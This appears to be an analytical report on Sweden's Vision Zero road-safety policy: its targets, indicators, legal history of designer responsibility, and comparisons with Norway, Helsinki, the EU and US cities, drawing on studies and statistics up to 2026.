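Roundabouts make crashes less deadly because drivers have to slow down and cars collide at a shallow angle instead of side-on. Tingvall says that a study he came across in early 1995 changed how he thought about safety. In that study, roundabouts cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90 percent compared with ordinary junctions, but did little to prevent crashes with minor injuries. Some roundabouts have more crashes than the traffic lights they replace.

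Sweden uses speed cameras on dangerous stretches of road and tells drivers where they are. The aim is to slow traffic there, and the authorities regard catching speeders as an undesirable side effect. Almost half of all traffic on state roads in general exceeds the limit, but Eveby and Håkansson report that fewer than 5 percent of vehicles do so at the cameras.

Most Swedes already wore seat belts in the mid-1990s, but only about 40 percent of the car occupants who died wore one. Researchers found that people who did not buckle up mostly approved of seat belts, so more information was unlikely to help. The alternative was a reminder that keeps flashing and beeping until the driver buckles up. In 2006 Maria Krafft and colleagues published observations of 3,000 Swedish drivers. Belt use was 82.3 percent in cars without a reminder, 93.0 percent in cars with a mild one and 98.9 percent in cars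 with the full version. People who buy newer cars may be more careful to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

By 2017, 97 percent of Sweden's public transport buses had an alcohol interlock, a breath-testing device that stops a vehicle from starting if the driver has been drinking. That figure doesn't measure how many lives the devices saved, and buses are a small part of traffic. Tingvall thinks it is unrealistic to make every sober driver take a breath test before every trip, and he counts technology against drunk driving among the parts of his programme that did not happen.

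### Interim targets and yearly indicators

Sweden missed its early interim targets. In 1997, 541 people died on Swedish roads. The target for 2000 was fewer than 400 deaths, but about 590 people died that year. In 1998 parliament set a target of halving deaths by 2007, but 471 people died in 2007, more than 200 above the target. Belin judges that both targets were more or less unrealistic given the long-term trend, and suggests that politicians set them mainly to push other people to do more.

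The next target was to halve deaths again by 2020. In that year, the first of the pandemic, 204 people died, well under half of the 471 who died in 2007. But Sweden had stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010. Between 21 and 38 people a year died by suicide in traffic from 2022 to 2024, and adding a similar number to the 2020 figure would bring it to about half the 2007 figure.

The current target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, half the average for 2017 to 2019. To see whether the country is on course, officials also track conditions that are known to affect deaths and injuries, and publish the results every year. Hurtig (2024), in *Analys av trafiksäkerhetsutvecklingen 2023*, reports these among others:

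| Indicator | 2020 | 2023 | Needed by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on state roads with limits of 90–120 km/h that has a median barrier or similar separation | 85% | 85% | 96% |
| Traffic within the speed limit, state roads | 49% | 55% | 80% |
| Traffic within the speed limit, municipal streets | 67% | 63% | 80% |
| Length of urban streets with limits of 30 or 40 km/h instead of 50 | 66% | 70% | 99% |
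| Car occupants wearing seat belts | 96% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Cyclists wearing helmets | 43% | 47% | 80% |

Such indicators give an earlier warning than the death count, which can vary by up to 15 percent by chance alone. A year with few deaths may just be lucky, but whether a road has a barrier doesn't depend on chance.

Sweden is behind schedule for reducing annual road deaths to 133 by 2030. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics, counts 203 deaths in 2025, down from 213 in 2024. This was the lowest number since the Second World War, but only one fewer than in 2020. To meet the target, deaths would have to fall by about 8 percent every year, compared with 5 percent in 2025. *GNS möte nr 2 2026* (Mörk, 2026), the minutes of a national road-safety group, records the official assessment that the necessary pace of work will be hard to achieve in practice.

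### How much of the fall did the policy cause?

Road deaths in Sweden fell by 62 percent between 1997 and 2025, but they had already been falling for decades. They peaked at 1,313 a year in 1965 and 1966, according to the International Transport Forum's *Sweden road safety*. They fell by an average of 2.8 percent a year between 1966 and 1997, and by 3.4 percent a year after that. Much of that difference comes from the change in how Sweden counts suicides. If 30 suicides are added to the 2025 total, the rate after 1997 drops to 3.0 percent.

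The old trend might not have continued without a new policy, however. By the early 1980s Sweden already had speed limits and laws on drink-driving, seat belts and helmets, but its road death rate still rose from 9.1 per 100,000 people in 1982 to 10.6 in 1989. A deep recession helped bring deaths down in the early 1990s, so ending the earlier period in 1997 makes the old trend look more favorable.

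Great Britain is a useful comparison because it did not adopt a national goal of zero road deaths in the 1990s. About 3,600 people died on its roads in 1997 and 1,556 in 2025, a fall of 57 percent. Sweden's deaths also fell by 57 percent if the 30 suicides are included. Since 2015, British deaths have fallen by only 10 percent, according to Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026), while Swedish deaths have fallen by 22 percent, from 259 to 203.

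Safer cars explain part of the fall in both countries. Anders Kullgren of the Swedish insurer Folksam estimates that better crash protection has cut the risk of death by 85 percent since the 1980s (figures in Mörk's minutes). Sweden helped make cars safer. Tingvall's agency paid for the second round of the crash tests that became Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, and later bought only top-rated cars. If those tests also saved lives in Britain, comparing the two countries understates the effect of Sweden's policy.

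The contribution of 2+1 roads is easier to estimate. If the 2,000 kilometres converted by 2011 originally had a proportional share of the deaths on those wide roads, about 54 people a year died on them before the conversion. An 80 percent reduction would save about 43 lives a year, or roughly a sixth of the 270 or so by which annual road deaths fell between 1997 and 2010. The true share may be higher, since the authorities probably converted the busiest stretches first. Over 25 years, 43 lives a year would add up to about 1,100, which fits Tingvall's estimate that the roads have saved more than 1,000.

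Sweden might have built these roads without Vision Zero, but probably not as soon. At the end of 1998, the Road Administration's ten-year plan included no special funding for them. Then two crashes in January and February 1999 killed 13 children, and the government had to respond. The agency suggested only a stricter licence for minibus drivers. Ministers instead announced a programme that began with rebuilding the 100 most dangerous national roads. Average yearly spending on safety investments rose from about 300 million kronor in 1996–1999 to almost 1.9 billion in 2000–2005. Belin argues that if the crashes had happened before 1997, the response would have dealt only with drivers. He helped create the policy and may overrate it, but the agency's suggestion supports him because it, too, dealt only with drivers.

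Road deaths then fell by more than half between 2002 and about 2013. Belin attributes the decline to the new roads, cameras, lower speed limits and safer vehicles, as well as the 2008 economic crisis and the new way of counting suicides. The evidence that Vision Zero changed what Sweden built is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused any particular share of the decline.

### Who is still dying

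Of the 203 people who died in 2025, 99 were in cars and nine in lorries or buses. The rest included 28 motorcyclists, 27 pedestrians and 25 cyclists. Men made up 71 percent of the dead, and people aged 65 or over made up 39 percent. Nine were children, none of whom was travelling in a car, lorry or bus.

Nearly three quarters of the deaths happened outside built-up areas, most often on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h, many of which have no barrier. A head-on crash at 80 km/h exceeds what Tingvall's model allows, and even at 70 the model assumes that everyone is sober, belted and within the limit, which is often not the case. According to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024*, 30 percent of the car drivers who died in 2024 were not wearing a seat belt, although only about 3 percent of car occupants go without one. That makes an unbelted driver roughly 14 times as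 likely to die as a belted one, but part of the difference may be that people who don't wear a belt also speed or drink more often.

### Serious injuries and cyclists

Serious injuries have not fallen as deaths have, and the two available measures moved in opposite directions in 2025. Police reports show 1,529 people with severe injuries that year, down from 1,597 in 2024. Sweden bases its target on an estimate from hospital data, which counts anyone likely to be left with a permanent medical impairment of at least 1 percent. By that measure about 5,000 people were seriously injured in 2025, around 5 percent more than the year before. The average for 2017 to 2019 was 3,700, and the target for 2030 is 2,800.

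Some of the increase reflects better reporting. Since 2021 the law has required emergency hospitals to report traffic injuries, and Hurtig attributes the rise up to 2023 to that change. But Trafikverket found a further increase in 2024 using an index designed to be less sensitive to changes in reporting.

Cyclists now make up just over half of the seriously injured, and the number of cyclists who die has not changed in 15 years. About 80 percent of cycling accidents involve no other road user. Median barriers and safer cars do not protect a cyclist who slips on ice or hits a pothole. Electric scooters, which Sweden counts as cycles, have added to the injuries. Investigators could establish helmet use for 13 riders killed on scooters between 2019 and 2024, and 12 of them had no helmet.

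Sweden does not count pedestrian falls as road accidents, so the 5,000 excludes them. Falls seriously injured about 2,700 pedestrians in 2025, down from an average of 3,100 a year in 2017 to 2019. Sweden has a separate target for falls, 2,300 by 2030, and is closer to meeting it than its target for the injuries that Vision Zero covers.

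## Who became responsible for road safety in Sweden

Before Vision Zero, Swedish traffic law placed almost all responsibility for safety on individual road users, who had to take whatever care the circumstances required. The people who designed the roads, made the cars or ran the bus companies had no comparable duty. The government's 1997 bill proposed that these "system designers" should always have ultimate responsibility for the safety of the whole road system.

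### The chain of responsibility

*Safe System*, a manual from the World Road Association (PIARC), describes the Swedish principle as making designers responsible for the system's safety and users responsible for following its rules. If users fail to follow them, responsibility returns to the designers, who must take further measures.

Seat-belt reminders are a good example of the chain of responsibility. The law already required people to wear the belts that carmakers fitted, but some did not. Designers then had to act, and carmakers could do so by installing reminders.

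The 1997 bill listed lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability as reasons why road users might fail. Lack of acceptance covers people who knowingly break a rule. PIARC likewise holds that the system must eventually protect people who act illegally, although for now authorities should concentrate on people who obey the rules and anyone endangered by those who don't.

The bill defined system designers as the public and private bodies responsible for roads, vehicles, transport services, and supporting services such as education, police surveillance, rescue and medical care. Belin and Tillgren point out in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts* (2012) that this definition covers almost everyone except individual road users.

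### Responsibility and blame

Suppose a driver speeds past a school and kills a child. A court can punish the driver, who is to blame for the death, but the next driver may speed too. Only the municipality can narrow the street or build a raised crossing, so it has the job of preventing another death.

In *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero* (2006), the philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist calls these backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. In her analysis, individuals are still responsible under Vision Zero for what they have done and, to some degree, for future safety, but designers now also have an explicit forward-looking responsibility.

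Designers can therefore take on more responsibility without users having any less. When a hospital introduces a second check on drug doses, the nurse must still read the label. Swedish drivers also kept their legal duties. The Traffic Ordinance of 1998, issued a year after parliament adopted Vision Zero, still requires road users to take care.

People might still behave as if their responsibility had shrunk. Tingvall recalls that many had a moral reaction to the idea of moving responsibility to designers, and worried that citizens would stop acting responsibly. A philosophical distinction cannot settle how people would behave. But drivers would have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit of a median barrier, and the large drop in deaths on 2+1 roads suggests that this did not happen.

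Whoever has forward-looking responsibility can also be blamed for failing to act on it. If the municipality leaves the street as it is and a second child dies there, people can fairly blame the municipality. Tingvall and his colleagues went further in 1996, in five principles they wrote for road authorities. Under the last one, whoever is responsible for the road system's design is responsible for every death or loss of health in it (reproduced in Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues, *Nullvisjonen og Safe System*, 2025). Designers therefore had good reason to be wary of a law that made this principle binding.

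### Four inquiries and a narrow law

Belin and Tillgren followed the attempt to write such a law from 1997 to 2009. The government had promised an inquiry in the 1997 bill, but outside pressure helped get it started. After a crash killed two men in 1998, Brittmarie Utterström, the head of the National Society for Road Safety, accused the Road Administration of causing their deaths. The newspaper Expressen ran a series of critical articles, and the government included the inquiry in its 1999 road-safety programme. In the same programme, the government announced a review of how the society used its government funding, which Belin and Tillgren interpret as a warning to the society not to attack its funder.

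Three more inquiries followed:

| Report | What the inquiry recommended | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A law on the safety responsibility of all system designers | Pursued only the proposal for a road inspectorate |
| 2002 | Clarify designers' legal liability | Opened an inspectorate in 2003, without passing a liability law |
| 2006 | Start with a safety duty for the national road authority and extend it to others later | Ordered further work on the question |
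| 2008 | A duty on all road authorities, including municipalities | Created the Swedish Transport Agency in 2009, again without the duty |

The 2000 inquiry found that designers' responsibility for preventing traffic injuries was essentially unregulated, unlike responsibility for safety at work or in other kinds of transport. Six years later, the third inquiry found that responsibility still rested almost entirely on the individual road user.

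A legal duty finally came from a 2008 European Union directive that Sweden had opposed. The directive covered only the trans-European network, a small part of Sweden's roads that carries 62 percent of the traffic on the national network. The Transport Agency proposed applying the duty to every road authority, and most of the organisations that commented on the scope also wanted to go beyond the directive. The Road Administration, which would have had to pay much of the cost, objected that the cost estimates were too vague. The government then limited the new Road Safety Act to the trans-European network, citing the risk of excessive costs and its wish to avoid more regulation.

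On those roads, the authority must continually take the measures needed to prevent serious injuries, and deal with immediate risks first. Belin and Tillgren do not mention that the duty extends only to what is reasonable, given the costs and benefits and other ways to reduce the risk. Even the old text of the law had this limit, as the government's later bill, *Ändringar i vägsäkerhetslagen* (2021), shows by printing the old and new texts side by side.

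The Act therefore brought back the kind of weighing that Tingvall had wanted to remove from road safety. It also appears weaker than the British ALARP rule, which can require a safeguard that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth. Swedish law does not explicitly favour safety in this way.

The other legal change of the period was an ordinance that, from February 2009, required state agencies to buy only cars that met high safety and environmental standards. The same applied to the car travel they paid for. The cars also had to have alcohol interlocks as far as possible.

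### The law since 2022

In February 2022 Sweden extended the Road Safety Act to the national trunk roads, all motorways and some roads built with EU money. The amending law, *Lag om ändring i vägsäkerhetslagen (2010:1362)* (2021), requires the authorities to assess their whole network at least every five years and put each stretch into a safety category. They must then identify the stretches that need improvement, plan the measures in order of priority and carry them out, though the law still requires only what is reasonable.

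The Act still leaves out most roads. The trunk network makes up about 8,000 of the 98,500 kilometres of state roads. The extension to motorways affects few municipalities, since they run only about 30 of Sweden's 2,000 kilometres of motorway. Transportstyrelsen, the Transport Agency, had asked for the Act to cover expressways outside the trunk network, but the final text does not list them. Cyclists, the largest group among the seriously injured, rarely ride on the roads the Act covers.

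A committee report from Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, explains that the EU was again the reason for the change. Sweden had to implement a 2019 directive by December 2021.

### Why the duty stayed narrow

One of Belin and Tillgren's explanations is that the group was too vaguely defined. A law must identify who has to do what, and it is hard to write one duty that fits a carmaker, a driving school and an ambulance service. International law was little help, since the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic also puts nearly all responsibility on the road user.

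The inquiries responded by narrowing the proposal to road authorities, which made it clearer but created a political problem. Belin and Tillgren analyse this using the American political scientist James Q. Wilson's classification of laws by who benefits and who bears the burden. A duty on all designers would have spread the burden widely, but a duty on road authorities placed it on a few well-organised bodies, while the benefits were still spread over everyone who uses a road. The authorities had a strong reason to object, but no road user stood to gain enough to campaign for the law.

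Such laws do sometimes pass. Wilson's example is the American car-safety law of 1966, which imposed costs on a few manufacturers for the benefit of the public. He argued that passing such a law takes a skilled campaigner who can use a scandal or crisis to expose opponents, as Ralph Nader did when General Motors had him investigated. Utterström briefly had a similar role in Sweden, but her campaign led to an inquiry rather than a law.

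The Road Traffic Inspectorate might have kept up the pressure, but it had no formal legal basis for its work and had to rely on dialogue. It opened in 2003 as an independent unit inside the Road Administration and was told to analyse traffic conditions and encourage others to prevent serious crashes. It criticised many designers, including its parent agency, for their lack of commitment, and accused the agency of lacking a safety culture.

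The Inspectorate closed when the Transport Agency opened in 2009. The same reform merged the regulators for rail, aviation and shipping, so the closure is weak evidence that anyone wanted to silence the Inspectorate. Sweden lost a persistent critic of the road authority, but the Transport Agency supervises the Road Safety Act from outside the body that builds the roads, an advantage the Inspectorate never had.

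Wilson's theory fits the Road Administration's objection and the government's stated worries about cost. It also helps explain why the EU succeeded, since road authorities were less organised at EU level. But Belin and Tillgren worked from official documents, which show what ministers said more reliably than what persuaded them.

### What Sweden used instead of liability

Hysing (2021) finds in *Responsibilization* that Swedish authorities moved responsibility to designers through "soft governance", meaning persuasion and cooperation instead of legal compulsion. Belin and Tillgren count twelve government initiatives of this kind between 1997 and 2009.

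Crash ratings were probably the most effective. Euro NCAP tests how well a car protects adults, children and pedestrians, checks for equipment such as electronic stability control, and publishes a rating of one to five stars. Manufacturers may legally sell a car with a poor rating, but they risk losing buyers to a safer competitor. Nævestad and colleagues credit this competition with encouraging seat-belt reminders and collision-avoidance systems. In *Vision Zero and ways to work*, Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, also credits market demand with making cars safer. By 2008 Volvo had set its own goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in one of its cars by 2020, according to Trafikverket's timeline, *A long tradition of systematic traffic safety work* (2010).

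Car safety ratings work because buyers can choose a safer car and benefit from it themselves. Few people can choose a safer road to work, so rating roads in the same way would put much less pressure on the authority that runs them.

Public purchasing added to the demand for safer vehicles. An agency that buys hundreds of cars or hires a bus company can require safety equipment in the contract, and a supplier that refuses loses the sale. The 2009 ordinance made such requirements compulsory for state agencies when buying, but imposed no duty on vehicle manufacturers.

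Sweden used joint reviews for problems that no single organisation could solve. These were called OLA, a Swedish acronym for objective facts, solutions and action plans. The facts could come from the road authority's in-depth investigations of fatal crashes. Designers then met to discuss solutions, and each stated what it was willing and able to do. After a lorry killed a cyclist, for example, a municipality might offer to rebuild the junction and a haulage company to improve its drivers' view. Nobody had to admit fault, which probably made it easier to take part.

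Sweden later used the same method to set national interim targets. Trafikverket's *Management by objectives* lists the police, the Work Environment Authority, the insurer Folksam and Toyota Sweden among the participants, who gave their views on the targets and described the measures they planned. A newer version is the action plan for 2022 to 2025, which Trafikverket's *250 åtgärder* summarises. Some of its commitments are easy to check, such as Trafikverket's plan to extend speed cameras to at least 300 kilometres of road in 2022, 370 in 2023 and 500 in both 2024 and 2025. Others are less useful because it is hard to tell later whether they were kept, such as a promise to hold talks with the police and reach agreements "when needed".

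### Failed law or slow success?

Belin and Tillgren offer two readings of this history. It may be a classic failure of implementation if judged by the aim of making all designers legally responsible. But the aim behind the law was to make designers act, and other methods might achieve that. In this more hopeful reading, Swedish society was gradually coming to accept designers' responsibility, and a later law might just confirm what had become normal. Belin helped create the policy, which may have made him more sympathetic to this reading.

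There is good evidence that Sweden did not need a broad legal duty to make its roads safer. The sharp rise in spending on safer roads and much of the fall in deaths came before the Road Safety Act of 2010, which covered few roads. In *How dreams can become reality*, published 20 years after parliament's decision, Trafikverket describes the spread of Vision Zero as "not a matter of a law or any government decree".

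Voluntary methods work best when designers have their own reason to cooperate. Carmakers could use safety to sell cars, and the state could pay for barriers on its own roads. A municipality that lowers a speed limit may get complaints from drivers and no extra income. Compliance with speed limits on municipal streets fell between 2020 and 2023. A legal duty might have helped, but legal duties don't guarantee progress. The Act already covered some fast state roads, yet the share of traffic on fast state roads that travelled on stretches with a median barrier or similar separation did not rise over the same years.

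The legal history since 2009 is also evidence against the view that designers' responsibility became an accepted norm. Sweden extended the duty only when an EU directive required it. Vision Zero got many designers to do more, but it largely failed to create a duty that would remain if they became less willing.

### Norway's weaker version

Norway adopted its own Vision Zero in 2001, which gives designers less responsibility than Sweden's does. Under its action plan for 2006 to 2009, road users must be careful and avoid deliberate violations, while the authorities must provide roads that encourage safe behaviour and protect people from the fatal consequences of "unconscious" errors. Nævestad and colleagues see this as the main difference from Sweden, where designers are also responsible for protecting people who knowingly break the rules.

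Two drivers might leave the same road and die hitting the same rock face, one because he fell asleep and the other because he was racing a friend. The Swedish principle obliges designers to respond to both deaths, while the Norwegian wording clearly covers only the first. A barrier put up for the sleepy driver may also save the racer, so the difference matters more for technology aimed at deliberate violations. The Norwegian plan was cautious about such technology. Under the plan, the authorities would follow trials of speed-assistance systems and consider whether to promote seat-belt reminders for existing cars.

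Elvebakk and Steiro (2007), as summarised by Nævestad and colleagues, attribute the difference to how the two countries adopted the goal. Sweden debated Vision Zero at length as a policy of its own, while Norway introduced it as part of a larger transport plan without first investigating what it would involve. Nævestad and colleagues also point to Norway's many county roads with little traffic, since making all of them safe even for people who speed may be unrealistic.

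Elvebakk and Steiro also interviewed Norwegian officials and interest groups about Vision Zero. The road-safety organisation Trygg Trafikk criticised the Swedish version for neglecting road users, and the police saw Vision Zero mostly as a continuation of existing work. Cyclists' and environmental groups complained that the policy served motorists and did little for other forms of travel.

Nævestad and colleagues want Norway to adopt as official policy the Safe System, the international approach of designing roads so that human error doesn't kill people. Most of the literature they reviewed treats the stronger Swedish view of designers' responsibility as part of this approach. But Norway's record suggests that a country can reduce deaths without adopting that view. Fatal crashes there fell by 71 percent between 2000 and 2020 while traffic grew by 35 percent, and by 2024 Norway had recorded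 Europe's lowest road death rate for nine years in a row.

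## What happened in other countries and cities that adopted the goal

### Helsinki's year without a road death

From July 2024 to July 2025, nobody died in traffic in Helsinki, a city of almost 690,000 people. In the 1980s and early 1990s, 20 to 30 people died in traffic there each year, according to *City of Helsinki records zero pedestrian fatalities in 2019* (Mehmet, 2020).

By the rule of three, one year without a death is compatible with a long-run average of up to three deaths a year. The true average may be higher still, because people singled out these twelve months only after they had passed without a death. Four people had died in the city in 2024 before the run began. The Journal reports that in 2019, an earlier good year, no pedestrians or cyclists died but two people in vehicles did. Still, even four deaths a year would be a small fraction of the old toll, and luck cannot explain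 a drop that large.

Helsinki cut its traffic deaths to zero mostly by slowing traffic. It introduced a 40 km/h limit in 1987, lowered the limit to 30 on some streets in 1992 and on many more in 2004, and made 30 the general limit in 2019. A car has 44 percent less kinetic energy at 30 km/h than at 40. In *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (Heinz, 2025), Roni Utriainen, a traffic engineer for the city, says the 30 km/h limit now covers more than half of the streets and calls it a key measure but not a sufficient one.

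The best evidence comes from the 2004 change, because some streets kept their old limits and can be used for comparison. Transport for London's *Road safety in Helsinki* reports figures from Helsinki's own transport authority. Between 1998–2003 and 2005–2009, injury crashes fell by 9 percent on the streets with lower limits compared with the others. Where the limit dropped from 40 to 30 km/h, pedestrian injuries fell by 19 percent and injuries to people in motor vehicles by 34 percent. After the 2019 change, injury crashes across the city fell by 29 percent, but the authority says the pandemic and a change in how officials gather the statistics probably contributed.

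Helsinki also built 60 fixed speed cameras, mainly on streets with limits of 40 km/h or more, and put physical traffic calming on the slower ones. Planners narrowed roads and planted trees to make drivers more cautious, according to The Week's *Helsinki's year of zero road fatalities*. Bologna has since taken a similar approach, setting a 30 km/h limit on 70 percent of its municipal roads from January 2024. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Bologna targets slower speeds for safer streets* (2025) reports no pedestrian deaths in the first year, though one year is again a short period to judge by.

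Finland as a whole had 180 road deaths in 2025, only one fewer than in 2024, according to Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December*. A 30 km/h limit is practical on city streets, where most trips are short. It would multiply travel times on country roads, so those roads need other measures, such as Sweden's median barriers.

### Norway and the European Union

In Norway, which had Europe's lowest road death rate in 2024, deaths rose from 87 that year to 111 in 2025. These are preliminary figures from the road-safety organisation Trygg Trafikk, reported in MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years* (2026). Men accounted for 94 of the deaths, the most since 2016. Cyclist deaths rose to 11 and pedestrian deaths to 10, and 24 motorcyclists died.

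The 28 percent rise is only limited evidence of a policy failure because the numbers are small. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Even in 2025, Norway had only about 20 deaths per million people, roughly the same as Sweden. The rise is still a reason to look for a cause, and a second year like it would be much stronger evidence that something has gone wrong.

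The European Union aims to halve road deaths from their 2019 level by 2030 and bring them close to zero by 2050. About 19,400 people died on EU roads in 2025, 3 percent fewer than in 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. About 22,800 people died in 2019, so the EU would now have to cut deaths by about 10 percent every year to meet the 2030 target.

Only Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Poland and Romania are on track to meet the EU target, although Bulgaria and Romania still have some of the highest road death rates in the EU. Sweden, which has the lowest, is not on track. A percentage cut is probably easier for a country that has yet to take the cheap and obvious precautions, so a missed target can be a poor guide to how dangerous a country's roads are.

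The EU also controls few of the things that would reduce road deaths. It sets safety rules for vehicles and major roads and helps pay for improvements, but national and local authorities do most of the daily work. In the United States, where most of the adopters are cities, the gap between what they promised and what they have the power to do is wider.

### Eighteen American cities

By early 2020, at least 68 American cities had adopted Sweden's long-term goal of ending traffic deaths and pledged to meet it, typically within 5 to 15 years.

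Ferenchak (2023), in *U.S. Vision Zero Cities*, examined 18 cities that made the pledge between 2012 and 2016 and averaged at least five fatal crashes a year. Using federal records from 2007 to 2019, Ferenchak compared each city's average before and after its pledge and tested whether the difference was larger than yearly variation would explain.

Three of the 18 cities had fewer fatal crashes after the pledge, but the fall was statistically significant only in New York and Chicago. The other 15 had more, and the rise was significant in five. Ten cities had a significant rise in crashes that killed pedestrians. Nearly all the cities had grown, but when Ferenchak divided the figures by population, New York and Chicago were still the only ones with a significant fall. But New York's rate rose in 2019, and Chicago's rose throughout the last four years of the study.

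These results don't show that the pledges failed. The study didn't compare these cities with similar ones that made no pledge. Road deaths were rising across the country for much of the period, so a city could have more deaths after its pledge but still fewer than it would have had without the goal. The years before the pledges also include a deep recession, when Americans drove less. Where fatal crashes are few, a real improvement can easily fail to reach statistical significance. In seven cities the rate rose after the pledge but began to fall in 2017 or 2018, possibly because the measures needed a few years to work.

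*Examining a Lost Decade for Traffic Safety in Large US Cities* (Schneider, Barbee and colleagues, 2026) compares traffic deaths per 100,000 people in 2008–2012 and 2018–2022 across the 100 largest US cities, which include 17 of Ferenchak's 18 early adopters. The rate rose by 15 percent in those 17 cities and by 40 percent in the other 83, a statistically significant difference.

But many of the adopters already had the advantage of being denser or richer than the other cities, and dense cities tend to have shorter trips, slower traffic and more people on public transport. After Schneider and colleagues adjusted for density, income and the number of people who commute by car, the rate had risen by 2.0 deaths per 100,000 in the early adopters and 3.2 in the rest. If adoption had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 11 percent of the time, so the difference was not statistically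 significant.

The data are consistent with both a useful effect and no effect, so they don't show that adoption made no difference. In a city of a million people, the gap would mean 12 fewer deaths a year, a worthwhile reduction if it is real. The comparison group also includes cities that adopted the goal later, such as Minneapolis in 2017, which would hide part of any benefit.

The early adopters also differed greatly from one another:

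| City | Deaths per 100,000 a year, 2008–2012 | 2018–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3.37 | 2.58 | −23.5% |
| Boston | 3.47 | 3.14 | −9.4% |
| San Francisco | 4.10 | 3.98 | −2.8% |
| Seattle | 4.14 | 4.29 | +3.6% |
| Chicago | 5.36 | 6.48 | +20.8% |
| Los Angeles | 6.50 | 7.94 | +22.1% |
| Denver | 6.36 | 8.78 | +37.9% |
| Portland, Oregon | 4.83 | 8.15 | +68.8% |

Chicago, one of the two successes up to 2019, appears here with a significant rise. Its reputation depends on which years one compares.

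### New York and Los Angeles

New York adopted the goal in 2014, after several years of pressure from Transportation Alternatives, a group that campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport. That year the city lowered its general speed limit to 25 miles an hour and began to build what became the world's largest speed-camera programme. Streetsblog USA's *Five Things to Learn From NYC's Decade of Vision Zero Successes* summarises the group's review of the first ten years. Traffic deaths were 16 percent lower than in the previous decade. Pedestrian deaths fell by 29 percent in the city but rose by 67 percent nationally. In 2023, 258 people still died in traffic, and cyclist deaths were the second highest on record.

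Some of the city's most useful changes were cheap. It cost about $1,200 per junction to reprogram the signals so that pedestrians could start crossing before cars turned. The city spent $10.5 million on a campaign telling drivers and pedestrians to take care after dark. Transportation Alternatives estimates that this money could have built more than 17 miles of protected bike lanes.

In January 2017 the mayor of Los Angeles, Eric Garcetti, and 13 other city leaders pledged to carry out a plan to end traffic deaths by 2025. The police counted about 302 traffic deaths in 2024, more than the city's 268 homicides, according to KFF Health News' *‘They Don’t Return Home’*. An audit commissioned by the city's administrative officer and published in April 2025 concluded that enthusiasm at City Hall had faded. The auditors cited the pandemic, personality conflicts, "lack of total buy-in for implementation"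 and disputes over how to run the programme. They also found competing interests among city departments and inconsistent investment in the most dangerous streets.

Residents also resisted. When Los Angeles removed traffic lanes in the coastal district of Playa del Rey in 2017, angry commuters sued and tried to recall the local councilman, and the city restored the lanes within months. Los Angeles also could not copy New York's cameras, because California did not allow them until a 2023 law authorised trials in six cities.

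Money is therefore only part of the explanation. Lower speed limits and signal changes cost little, but somebody has to be willing and legally able to order them. That is easier in New York, where only 22.6 percent of commuters drive to work alone, the lowest share among Ferenchak's cities. Most commuters in Los Angeles drive alone, so narrowing a street there inconveniences far more voters. New York also began with about half of Los Angeles's death rate. Because of these differences, the two cities illustrate what follow-through looks like, but comparing them is a poor way to measure its effect.

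### The national rise and fall

The federal government counted 32,744 road deaths nationwide in 2014, the year New York adopted the goal. Deaths peaked at 43,230 in 2021. NHTSA's revised figure for 2024 is 39,254, still 20 percent above 2014. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, down 6.7 percent from 2024.

The National Safety Council reports a steeper fall for 2025, of 12 percent to 37,810 deaths, according to AutoConnectedCar's *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Fell 12% in 2025, Even as Americans Drove More* (2026). The council also includes deaths off public roads and deaths up to a year after the crash, while the federal count includes only deaths on public roads within 30 days. Comparing the council's figure for 2025 with the federal figure for 2024 would give a fall of less than 4 percent, which matches neither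 series.

Deaths fell by another 2.5 percent in the first half of 2026, to 16,750. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) puts the rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA recorded rates of 0.99 and 1.03 in the first two quarters of 2014, so American roads are about as dangerous per mile as they were when the first big cities adopted the goal. Deaths have fallen nationally every quarter since the spring of 2022, so a city that reports fewer deaths over those years needs to show that it did better than places without a plan.

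### Does the goal work where cities invest?

Leah Shahum, founder of the Vision Zero Network, a non-profit that helps American communities pursue the goal, argues that citywide totals hide the successes. Her Streetsblog USA article, *Where Cities are Investing, Vision Zero is Working*, lists results from places that cities rebuilt. In Austin, serious and fatal crashes fell by 86 percent at sites with traffic calming and by 42 percent at protected intersections. She thinks too many places make the pledge and write a plan but then do little.

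Some of these results are weaker than they look, because cities may have picked junctions that had just had unusually bad years. The same could have happened with Sweden's 2+1 roads. If every junction in a city averages three serious crashes a year, and officials pick those that had six last year, the average at those junctions will probably fall back to three even if nobody changes them, an apparent 50 percent improvement. Comparisons with similar streets are more convincing. Philadelphia's rebuilt sites had 34 percent fewer fatal and serious crashes relative to the trend on its most dangerous streets, and Orlando's night-time crashes fell by 34 percent on stretches with better lighting, compared with 8 percent citywide.

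A few whole cities have done well too. Hoboken, a dense city across the river from Manhattan, has gone eight years without a traffic death. It was helped by removing parking spaces near corners so that drivers and pedestrians can see each other. At New York's death rate, a city of its size would have had about 12 deaths in that time, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But Hoboken covers little more than a square mile and has few fast roads.

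Shahum's distinction explains how good local results can coexist with bad citywide ones. If the rebuilt sites had 3 percent of a city's serious crashes, even an 86 percent reduction there would lower the total by less than 3 percent. But if people decide which cities invested only after seeing the results, counting every city with fewer deaths as a serious adopter and every other city as a half-hearted one, no result could count against the goal.

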